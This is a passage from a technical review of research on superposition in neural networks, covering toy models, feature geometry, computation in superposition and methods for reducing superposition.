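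The best arrangement is easier to find for charges than for features. For up to 150 charges, the 2016 study found that every local minimum was only a few steps from the global one. Gradient descent on the toy model moves between shapes less easily. For their two-dimensional experiments, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. In larger networks, individual features jumped from one fraction to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did.

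### Features that differ or occur together

Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when features aren't identical by starting with five features in two dimensions with p = 0.05, which form a regular pentagon, and changing the frequency of one. The other four moved away from that feature as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, so this is the same kind of abrupt switch as in the two-feature model.

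*Toy Models of Superposition* also studies features that depend on one another. In a correlated set, either all features are active or none are, though their values still vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

Anticorrelated features ended up opposite each other. This adds no error, since an opposite pair fails only when both features are active. Correlated features ended up perpendicular when there were enough dimensions, because any overlap between them would cause errors every time they were active. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis, and the overlaps were between the sets. With two sets of three in three dimensions, training usually led to an octahedron in which each feature's opposite came from the other set.

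If large networks did the same, a researcher studying one narrow kind of input could treat the features active there as if they didn't overlap. Elhage and colleagues thought this might justify simple methods such as principal component analysis. They also warned that this approach wouldn't support claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

Two dimensions don't have room for three correlated pairs of features with perpendicular partners. At low p, the six features formed a hexagon with partners side by side. Elhage and colleagues noted that six independent features don't form a hexagon, although Chen and colleagues showed that the hexagon can have the lower loss for them too.

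As p increased, the partners merged, because sharing a direction reduces the error for features that occur together. If two features are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1, a network can store only their sum and output half of it for each. The total squared error then averages 1/12 per joint activation. Storing one feature exactly and dropping the other gives 1/3, four times as much. However, a network that stores only the sum cannot recover the two values separately. None of the three pairs had merged at p below about 0.05. One had merged between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three from 0.25. Above 0.5, the network did roughly what principal component analysis would do.

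### Correlations taken from real text

These correlated sets were still very simple. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used the statistics of real text instead. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of". Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word occurs there and 0 otherwise. The network is the ReLU output model, trained on about 1.6 million of these inputs. The features are still known exactly, but now have realistic frequencies and correlations.

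Interference is only noise when features are independent, but it can help when they are correlated. Suppose two words always appear together, and the network stores both in one dimension with W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. Each word's reading is half its own value plus half the other's, so both readings are exactly 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, even without a ReLU. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas storing the words in two separate directions would need a total of 2.

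The same holds for larger groups. If the data vary along only m directions, a linear network can reconstruct all n features exactly with squared weights that add up to m. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires every feature to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to nearly n. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the linear solution. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. The directions overlap, but a linear readout still recovers the features.

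The first test used twelve artificial "months", in which neighbouring months tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, which requires at least six dimensions for twelve features. With twelve dimensions, each month had its own dimension.

In the networks trained on Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clusters at m = 200. The clusters weakened as m increased to 800 and returned with weight decay. The twelve real months formed a circle at m = 1,000, with words like "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they occur with. No two month directions were perpendicular, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models. The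 main results also held for a second text collection and for a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far.

The network still needs its ReLU for many words. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network's output for it is almost zero. In real passages, the band members' names and other related words raise that output, and the R² exceeds 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contain "Beatles". However, related words also raise the output when "Beatles" is missing, and a negative bias has to suppress it. In one network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classed the 522 most frequent words as linear superposition and 4,073 others as readable only with a nonlinear step. The remaining 5,405 fell into neither group.

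A word can have a meaningful position even when the network represents it inaccurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 were still in the right cluster, because the network had learned which words they occur with before it had room to represent each one. At m = 200, the science words even divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, though the network could only partly reconstruct many of them.

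Circles can also form for a different reason. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the direction from one US city to another. All pairs of inputs occurred equally often, so there were no correlations to reproduce. The first network still placed the numbers on circles, and the second placed 1,000 cities on a map. Both tasks require underlying quantities, such as the sine of an angle or a city's longitude, and plotting these quantities produces the shape. Keeping only the two map coordinates in each city's representation lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those coordinates lowered it to 22%. Such a map can appear without superposition, so a circle is evidence of superposition only if it matches the way the features occur together.

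Weight decay can have a different effect when features are uncorrelated. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models with 1,000 features of unequal frequency and 10 to 100 dimensions, and found that stronger weight decay reduced superposition. The obvious way to shrink the weights in this case is to drop features.

### What random directions would show

Random directions can score close to the Welch bound, the floor on the average squared overlap, without any training. Researchers have taken closeness to this bound as a sign that a network arranges its features efficiently. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) took seven sets of random directions, calculated the interference under the best linear readout each set allows, and divided it by the floor. The ratios were between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

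This happens because, as they also proved, the excess over 1 depends only on how unevenly the features share the space, as measured by the leverage scores that Fred Zhang used to explain feature dimensionality. Random directions share the space almost evenly. A useless code that assigns every axis to several features also shares it evenly and scores exactly 1, even though no readout could determine which of the features on an axis is active.

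The same check applies to the 2022 results. For 400 random unit directions in 30 dimensions, each feature's dimensionality is about 1/(1 + 399/30), or 0.07, and the 400 values add up to about 28. Random directions therefore use nearly all the available dimensions without training, so a total close to m is weak evidence of special structure. The clusters at 1/2 and 2/3 are stronger evidence that training produced the polytopes, because random directions give every feature nearly the same small fraction and leave no group perpendicular to the rest.

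Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 matrices from released language models. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, whose learned directions are estimates of a model's features, and 16 were weight matrices from one model's neuron layers. All 40 were further from the floor than random directions in a matrix of the same shape, with scores from 1.0055 to 1.2018. To find out whether fitting an autoencoder alone causes this, they compared autoencoders for the small model SmolLM2-135M with ones trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy. In all ten layers, the autoencoders for the random copy were closer to the floor, with scores from 1.0038 to 1.0065. The excess therefore comes mostly from what the model had learned, though they made this comparison for only one model. Clusters like those in the word experiments would make the sharing uneven in this way, but the study doesn't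 test whether they are the cause.

In small networks trained on a computational task, the choice of loss mattered far more than any of this. Training with squared error gave scores of 18.6 to 32.3, because some feature directions were much shorter than others. Training with the fourth power of the error gave scores of at most 1.0006, compared with 1.0025 to 1.0187 for untrained networks.

### Stored examples and accidental sharing

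The 2022 networks received new inputs throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter, Hume and colleagues (2023) trained the same model on fixed data sets of different sizes. With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon. With many examples, the features formed the polygon and the examples looked disordered. At intermediate sizes, neither arrangement was clean, and the error on new inputs rose before falling again, a pattern known as double descent.

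The same reasoning explains both polygons. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each example has ten active ones. Two examples then share 0.01 active features on average, so their input vectors are almost always perpendicular. The network also receives only one example at a time. In the loss, each example therefore acts like a feature that never occurs with another, the easiest kind to store in superposition. A regular shape in the hidden layer therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the features of its data. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Marius Hobbhahn reported replicating most of these findings.

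Features can also share neurons when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied such networks. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, random starting weights can place several features near the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there.

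If each of 100 features starts closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron by chance, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations pushes each feature towards a single neuron, because the penalty for a direction of length one is 1 along an axis and 1.41 if it is split equally between two. If two features settle on the same neuron with opposite signs, they cause an error only when both are active, so the loss does little to separate them.

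Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and also observed it in trained ones. The result bears on whether superposition disappears in large enough networks. Even if superposition did disappear, some neurons could remain polysemantic, so counting those neurons wouldn't show whether the network had too few to give each feature its own.

### Codes that don't use directions

Everything so far assumes that a feature is a direction. The sixth of the fourteen questions was whether networks can also make good use of nonlinear representations, and the appendix to the 2022 paper shows what one could look like. To pack two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 into a single number t, choose a whole number Z and set

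t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.47 and y = 0.82, t is 0.482. The first decimal gives x roughly and the rest gives y exactly. Even with Z = 3, guessing the middle of each step for x leaves an average squared error of 1/108, compared with 1/12 for storing only one of the numbers or their average. A network can't compute the jumps in ⌊Zx⌋ exactly, but it can replace them with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues found that this version still beat the linear ones.

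In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts, Manning and colleagues found trained networks that do something similar. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Theirs had to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The smallest networks stored each position's token at a different order of magnitude, much as 472 stores three digits at three scales. To repeat the sequence, a network can read the largest component, subtract it, and continue with the next largest. All positions use the same directions, so no direction or subspace is specific to the token at position 3.

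Csordás and colleagues also intervened on the hidden state. They estimated the scale for each position and used it to replace individual tokens, which changed what the network repeated. The nonlinear code they found disproves the strong claim that networks *only* learn features as directions. However, it appeared where the hidden state was small for the amount it had to hold, and larger networks trained on the same task had linear representations. This fits the 2022 paper's guess that nonlinear codes are unusual.

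Recurrent networks can also use directions to store a sequence. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and others in which a network has to output each input after a fixed delay, so its state must hold the features of the current input and of every earlier input still due to be output. The analysed networks had two dimensions. In the linear recurrent ones, each stored input rotated until it reached the readout direction when it was due. Before then, its direction gave a negative reading, which a ReLU at the output set to zero. These networks stored five features with no delay, arranged in the familiar pentagon, and three, two and one at delays of one, two and three steps. Counting each feature once for every input held gives 5, 6, 6 and 4 items, so the two dimensions held about as much in each case. Only 8% to 54% of the training runs, depending on the setting, produced the geometries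 that the study analysed.

### Which results needed equal, independent features

The polytopes have proved the least general of the 2022 results. Even with independent features, the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues tends to form one large shared block, whereas the ReLU model forms small polytopes. Polytopes are also hard to find in larger networks with many active features, where Cowsik and colleagues and Guo and colleagues could treat the interference as random noise.

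Training also didn't keep overlaps as small as possible when the data was correlated. In the word experiments, related words had large positive overlaps, and these improved the reconstruction.

Two other findings held up in both the artificial and the text-based experiments. Networks with very little room for correlated features stored what the features had in common, while networks with more room began to separate the features. Features also overlapped where this did little harm, either because they were rarely active together or because each helped to predict the other.

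The second finding partly answers the fifth question, whether features that tend not to occur together can be packed more tightly. If 2m features form m pairs whose members never occur together, m dimensions can hold all of them without error, however often they are active. For the mixed correlations of real text, there are trained examples but no formula for how many features fit. Prieto and colleagues say they don't yet have a complete mathematical account of when a network exploits interference and when it filters it out.

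## Trained toy models that compute

Most of the networks in the previous section only had to reproduce their inputs. When a network has to compute something new, it can learn to use the same neurons for several functions, as the hand-built designs do. Whether this happens depends on the task and, to a surprising degree, on how heavily the loss penalizes large errors relative to small ones.

### The absolute-value network

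The 2022 paper had one example of computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which are usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing the absolute value of one input needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. With three inputs and six neurons, training found exactly this solution. Unlike the copying task in Nanda's early experiment, computing absolute values requires the network's hidden ReLU.

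The main experiment trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, with importance falling as 0.8^i. Without sharing neurons between features, the network could handle only 20. When features were common, each neuron served a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons served several, and the network computed absolute values for more than 20 features. The losses don't show how much the network gained from sharing, because changing the sparsity also changes the difficulty of the task.

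At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features still tended to serve one feature each, while others served many. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few more. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, and its weaker ones come from a mixture. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, where a neuron can look interpretable to someone who checks only the inputs that activate it most.

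Elhage and colleagues then worked out how one network with a little sharing did it. With equal weights, a neuron that responds to positive values of feature a and negative values of feature b computes ReLU(a − b) and sends the result to both outputs. If only a is active, at 0.4, both outputs receive 0.4, which is right for a and wrong for b.

The trained network instead used unequal weights, which reduce the false signal in the output for a but increase it in the output for b. The input weights were 2 for a and −1/2 for b, and the output weights were 1/2 for a and 2 for b. If only b is active, at −0.4, the neuron's activity is 0.2. The output for b receives the correct 0.4, and the output for a receives a false 0.1. If only a is active, at 0.4, the activity is 0.8. The output for a receives the correct 0.4, and the output for b receives a false 1.6.

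A second neuron suppresses the large false signal. It responds when a is positive and has a strong negative weight to b's output. In this example, it must subtract at least 4a from b's total so that the ReLU at the output gives zero. The network now gets b wrong when a is positive and b is active, but this is rare if both features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of this arrangement. They interpreted the few weights that didn't fit it as small biases that apply only under certain conditions.

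### Codes for AND formulas

In Adler and Shavit's construction, both inputs of an AND connect to the same small set of neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) tested whether training produces codes of this kind. The first network had 16 yes/no inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It had to learn to answer "yes" if at least one of eight ANDs was true, with each input belonging to exactly one AND. Between two and six inputs were on at a time.

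The trained weights looked disordered until they were sorted by placing the two inputs of each AND side by side and keeping only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In each of these neurons, the two inputs of an AND had almost identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons also had strongly negative biases, so a single input had little effect on them but two together switched them on.

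Neuron 4 responded to four different ANDs, so its activity alone doesn't show which one is true. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs and jointly excite only neurons 0 and 4. Inputs 3 and 11 jointly excite six neurons, and the output depends on the total.

The neurons with negative output weights pushed the output toward "no". The two inputs of an AND tended to have weights of opposite sign in these neurons. For example, inputs 3 and 11 largely cancel in neuron 3. Inputs 3 and 4 both excite it, and its negative output weight then offsets the false signal from neurons 0 and 4. The theoretical construction has no such neurons. They were rare when 90% of the training examples were positive, so they depend on the training data as well as on the formula.

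The code was regular enough that Adler and colleagues could infer the formula from the first-layer weights. They took the absolute values of these weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated best with its own. This recovered nearly every pair if the network had seen enough examples to learn the formula well.

This network has 16 neurons, enough to compute each of the eight ANDs on its own neuron and leave eight unused, so the ANDs didn't have to share neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produces overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes without overlap. This resembles the accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues found in networks with spare neurons.

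A harder test used 32 inputs, ANDs of four inputs each, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. At all three sizes, errors began to accumulate once the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how many codes fit into the weights. This limit is much lower than the theory allows for ANDs of two inputs, whose number can grow almost as the square of the number of neurons. But the test was also harder than the one in the theory, because four to six inputs were on at a time and every "no" example included an AND with three of its four inputs on.

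### The compressed-computation dispute

A clearer case of computation in superposition would be a network that must compute more functions than it has neurons, with a separate output for each function. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have one. As a small test case for methods that split a network's weights into simpler parts, they trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs.

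The obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. For values uniform between −1 and 1, the average square of ReLU(x) is 1/6, so ignoring half the features gives an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all the features alike. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

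Their network also used a fixed random matrix to place the 100 inputs along nearly perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, and the matrix's transpose to read the outputs back. A residual connection added the layer's input to its output, so the full target was x + ReLU(x). The residual connection was supposed to supply x, and the neurons were supposed to supply ReLU(x).

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that these parts change the task. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection returns each feature plus a little of all the others. The neurons have to correct this, and their real target is

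ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the features.

This extra term makes the task easier for a network with too few neurons. If one neuron serves two features and only the first is active, at 1, the target without mixing is (1, 0). The best output that treats both features alike is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. If M adds 0.3 of each feature to the other's target, the target becomes (1, 0.3), and an output of (0.65, 0.65) has a squared error of 0.245. With 100 features, M makes some combinations of features larger in the target and others smaller, and the network can use its 50 neurons for the larger ones.

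The experiments support this explanation. The trained network's advantage over the obvious solution grew with the size of the mixing matrix M, up to a point, and disappeared when M was removed. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the 50 largest eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand using only M. It beat the obvious solution too, but didn't perform as well as the trained network.

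Shi and colleagues add that the advantage also disappeared when a network trained with mixing was then trained further without it. So the mixing probably didn't just help training find a solution that would also have worked on the clean task. They also note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism of the trained network is still unknown. The main conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism, because the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

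### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, who is an author of all three studies, returned to the problem in July 2026. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each of the 100 features active with probability 0.02, so that two were active at a time on average. The network had 50 neurons and no biases. When trained with squared error, it still learned 50 features almost perfectly and ignored the other 50.

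They then trained the same network on the average fourth power of the error, and it learned all 100 features about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3% of the mean, compared with 100% under squared error. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave similar results. Measured by the fourth power, the loss of the obvious solution was 28 times that of the trained network. Outputting a constant for the ignored features only reduced this ratio to 26.

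They made the change because a fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, and ignoring a feature produces a large error. A short calculation shows why 2 is the dividing line.

Suppose the network treats all features alike, and a feature active at 1 produces an output of s for itself. Some of its activity also leaks into the other 99 outputs, because the signal passes through only 50 neurons. Borobia and colleagues proved a version of the Welch bound that covers any linear readout, including one that reads features along different directions from those that store them. With twice as many features as neurons, it implies that the squares of the leaked outputs add up to at least s² on average. The squared error for one active feature is therefore at least

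(1 − s)² + s²

which is smallest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The obvious solution has an error of 0 for half the features and 1 for the other half, so its average is also 1/2. Sharing gains nothing. Treating the features unequally doesn't help either, since no linear readout of 50 neurons can bring the total over all 100 features below 50.

When several features are active, one with a negative value can also cancel part of a positive feature's activity in the neurons they share. The obvious solution avoids this because each of its neurons serves only one feature.

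With fourth powers, it matters how the leak is distributed. If it spreads evenly over 99 outputs, each receives about s/10, and the error is

(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99

This reaches its minimum of about 0.006 at s = 0.82. The obvious solution still has an average error of 1/2, because 0 and 1 don't change when raised to a higher power. For a general exponent q, the leak term is s^q divided by 99^(q/2−1). The divisor is 1 at q = 2 and larger for every q above 2. Even at q = 2.5, the best shared solution has an error of about 0.18.

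The trained network's outputs were 0.81 times the correct value on average, close to the calculated 0.82. Its advantage over the obvious solution was a factor of 28, smaller than the calculated factor of about 90. Real codes leak more into some outputs than others, and more than one feature is often active.

Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing, since the absolute-value network used it and still shared its neurons. That network had a ReLU and a bias at the output, which can remove negative leaks and small positive ones. The compressed-computation network has linear outputs, so every leak counts as an error. This difference probably explains the different results, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, and nobody has reported changing only the output layer.

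### How the 50 neurons compute 100 functions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the input weights of the network trained on fourth powers fall into two well-separated groups, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two codewords therefore share about half a neuron on average.

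When a feature has a positive value, the neurons in its codeword activate in proportion to it, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. When the value is negative, the codeword neurons stay at zero and the others activate very slightly. The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the linear map that best undoes them. Because the codewords overlap so little, this amounts to reading each feature from the neurons in its own codeword.

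The outputs fall short of the correct values for a related reason. An active feature leaks into the outputs of all the features that share neurons with it, and nearly all of those are inactive. Scaling every output down reduces these many false signals but introduces a small error in the active feature's output.

If the network identifies a feature by its codeword, moving one feature's activity to another feature's codeword should switch the output to that other feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this for every pair of features with codewords of the same length, by placing the activity values that one feature produces on the other feature's neurons. In every case, the largest output was then the other feature's. The network therefore identifies a feature mainly by which neurons are active, and much less by their exact activity.

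They also tested how much of the network a simple description captures. Given the codewords, this description has only three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, another for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse readout. A network built this way had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one. Replacing parts of the description shows where the rest comes from:

| Input weights | Readout | Loss relative to the trained network |
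|---|---|---|
| Trained codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, every weight free | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Random five-neuron codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Designed five-neuron codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |

In the last row, every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, and a search procedure has reduced the overlaps between codewords. This code does slightly better than the trained codewords with the same three-number description. Small, even overlaps matter, but the codewords learned in training don't seem special.

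The remaining gap of about 13% is only partly explained. The large weights in the trained network vary, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted individual weights to a designed code in which all neurons belong to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much. The small difference between the trained readout and a pseudoinverse is also still unexplained.

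Restoring the random 1,000-dimensional embedding without the residual connection gave essentially the same network. A version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, but the researchers didn't check whether it used codewords.

### Bloom filters and dense circuits

Similar codes appeared independently in a network trained on a different task. In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a network with one ReLU layer to identify a few active tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The input was the sum of the active tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive weight. Whatever the weights, the network had to assign equal probability to each active token and zero to all others.

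A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. It assigns each item a few random positions in a row of bits, and sets those bits to 1 when the item is added. An item counts as present if all its bits are 1. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it can wrongly accept an item outside the set if the set's members have already set all its bits to 1.

The trained network gave each token a codeword of this kind and used exactly the same codewords in its input and output weights. The hidden layer evened out the activity, so a neuron shared by several active tokens had nearly the same activity as a neuron used by only one. The network gave a token a high probability if the active tokens together used every neuron in its codeword.

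The network's mistakes fit this account. It usually gave almost all the probability to the correct tokens, but occasionally an extra token received about the same share as the correct ones. In the case Gibson examined, the active tokens covered the extra token's entire codeword. Tokens with all but one neuron covered received a smaller share.

This kind of code makes almost no error on most inputs and a clear mistake on a few, whereas the codes in most of the theory make a small error on every input. Overlap between the active tokens' codewords even helps, because the codewords then cover fewer neurons and leave less room for false positives. Gibson couldn't fully explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal, and stresses that there is no evidence of Bloom filters in language models.

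Training doesn't always lead to sparse codewords, though. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on the universal AND. In the standard setting, with 100 inputs (three of them active) and 1,000 neurons, every neuron contributed to all 4,950 pairwise ANDs.

Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, one positive and one negative, in an apparently random pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into those with two positive weights, those with two negative weights, and those with one of each. Taking the bias as 0.05 and ignoring other inputs, their activities are:

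| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Both negative | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| One | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 and 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The last column has two entries because either input can have the positive weight. Adding the first two groups and subtracting the other two gives 0, 0 and 0.25, so multiplying by 4 gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. The network used this dense design even when it had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per AND.

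An approximate calculation in the paper suggests why. With k active inputs and m neurons, the variance of the noise is of order k²/m in the dense design and, ignoring logarithms, k/√m in the sparse design by Hänni and colleagues. The dense design is therefore less noisy when few inputs are active and there are many neurons. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active at once, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as outputting about 0.4 for each active member of a pair.

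Newgas's result is consistent with the earlier calculation, even though he used squared error with a linear readout, because he weighted the errors so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally. With three of 100 inputs active, three ANDs are true and 291 pairs have exactly one active input, so a true AND counts 97 times as much as one of those pairs. Missing a true AND then adds far more to the loss than a small false output, which favours sharing much as a fourth power does. The networks that learned AND formulas and Bloom filters used losses designed for probabilities instead of squared error.

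### Comparison with the theoretical codes

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their network appears to use the kind of random sparse code that Hänni and colleagues proposed. In both, each feature has a small set of neurons that overlaps slightly with the sets of other features, and a feature is read by combining the neurons in its set. The trained code is more regular than a random one, and the comparison with random codewords showed that this regularity lowers the loss considerably.

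The resemblance doesn't extend to the proofs. Hänni and colleagues prove a guarantee of small error for yes/no functions on every input with few active features, while the trained network computes graded values and systematically underestimates them. Their formula for the connection probability, log²(n)/√m, also applies only to large networks. With n = 100 features and m = 50 neurons, it gives about 3, but a probability can't exceed 1. Shi and colleagues likewise treat the match as a shared motif that doesn't establish the guarantee.

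Only the sparse circuit differs from the theoretical constructions, although Newgas presents the dense one as different. The dense circuit's readout adds or subtracts neurons according to the signs of their weights, as in the random layer of Hänni and colleagues. Training seems to have tuned that random design by replacing normally distributed weights with two fixed values.

It is harder to say how much training improves on a random code. Borobia and colleagues compared untrained codes with networks trained on either loss, with twice as many features as neurons. For yes/no features, they calculated how many can be active at once before a linear threshold can no longer read every feature reliably in the worst case:

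| Neurons | Fourth-power error | Untrained random code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 400 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The trained code's advantage over the random one, before rounding down to whole features, fell from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues trained every network for the same number of steps, so the largest may have needed more training. If the advantage keeps shrinking, random codes would be a good model of large trained networks, at least by this worst-case measure.

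Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that Gibson's and their own were the first trained toy models of computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues also count the absolute-value network and the networks trained on AND formulas. They disagree partly about standards, since the 2022 absolute-value network shared neurons, but its paper explained in detail only a case with little sharing. By either count, training can produce shared computation on several tasks, not just in the 2022 example.

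The functions in these experiments are all simple. Absolute value and ReLU each depend on one feature, and the other tasks combine yes/no inputs or identify which tokens are active. None of the networks had to compute a graded function of several features, such as a product.

These results also all come from networks with a single layer of nonlinear neurons. These networks have no later computation to protect from noise, so the experiments can't show whether a network would learn to correct errors or whether shared codes would survive without correction.

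## Attempts to reduce superposition, and the link to robustness

Elhage and colleagues thought controlling superposition was the most important of their questions in practice, because they wanted to be able to list every feature of a model. With a complete list, researchers could try to show, for example, that no feature related to deception takes part in some critical computation. If a network had no superposition and its features lined up with its neurons, listing the neurons would be enough.

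The phase diagram in "Toy Models of Superposition" gave reason to hope that superposition could be eliminated. The toy networks switched abruptly between sharing dimensions and not sharing them, which suggested that every model has some regime with no superposition. If the change had been gradual, removing superposition entirely might have been impossible. The remaining question would be how much performance a model loses by operating without superposition. This argument has weakened since 2022, because in large toy models Guo and colleagues found a transition with superposition on both sides.

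### Three routes and their expected costs

One approach is to train models without superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected this to work but to make the models perform much worse. Language models know about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, and a model with a separate neuron for every feature that rare would have to be enormous. In practice, though, the limit is computation rather than the number of neurons, and some architectures can add neurons without using them on every input.

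Another approach is to train an ordinary model and work out its feature directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders try to do. This doesn't affect the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. For a large model, researchers would also have to analyze a table of activations for millions of neurons across billions of tokens, and might have to break it down into a thousand times as many features as neurons. Ordinary training also does nothing to make the features easier to separate.

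A mixed strategy reduces superposition during training and then decodes whatever superposition remains. Elhage and colleagues expected the first small reduction to raise the loss very little. Training settles where a slight change in the amount of superposition barely affects the loss, so for small reductions the increase in loss grows roughly with the square of the reduction.

### Activation penalties and negative biases

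In the toy models, adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ to the loss is enough to remove superposition, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. However, the network then represents fewer features and has a higher loss. Suppose a feature with importance I is active at 1 and has a neuron to itself. Representing it adds about λ to the loss and ignoring it adds I, so the network drops features with an importance below about λ. Features spread over several neurons add a larger penalty, so the network drops them at a smaller λ. Lecomte and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty can also keep two features on one neuron when other neurons are free.

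In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) looked for a way to get more monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, without increasing the loss. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features, eight of them active on average, into 64 dimensions, and trained a network with one ReLU layer to recover them. With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each.

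The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1. No neuron fires at that value, which leaves no gradient to train on, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried.

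The loss was slightly lower than with ordinary training when there were more neurons than features, slightly higher with 256 to 512 neurons, and about the same with 128 or fewer. It was also lower than the loss of the best network trained with an activation penalty, which was about equally monosemantic.

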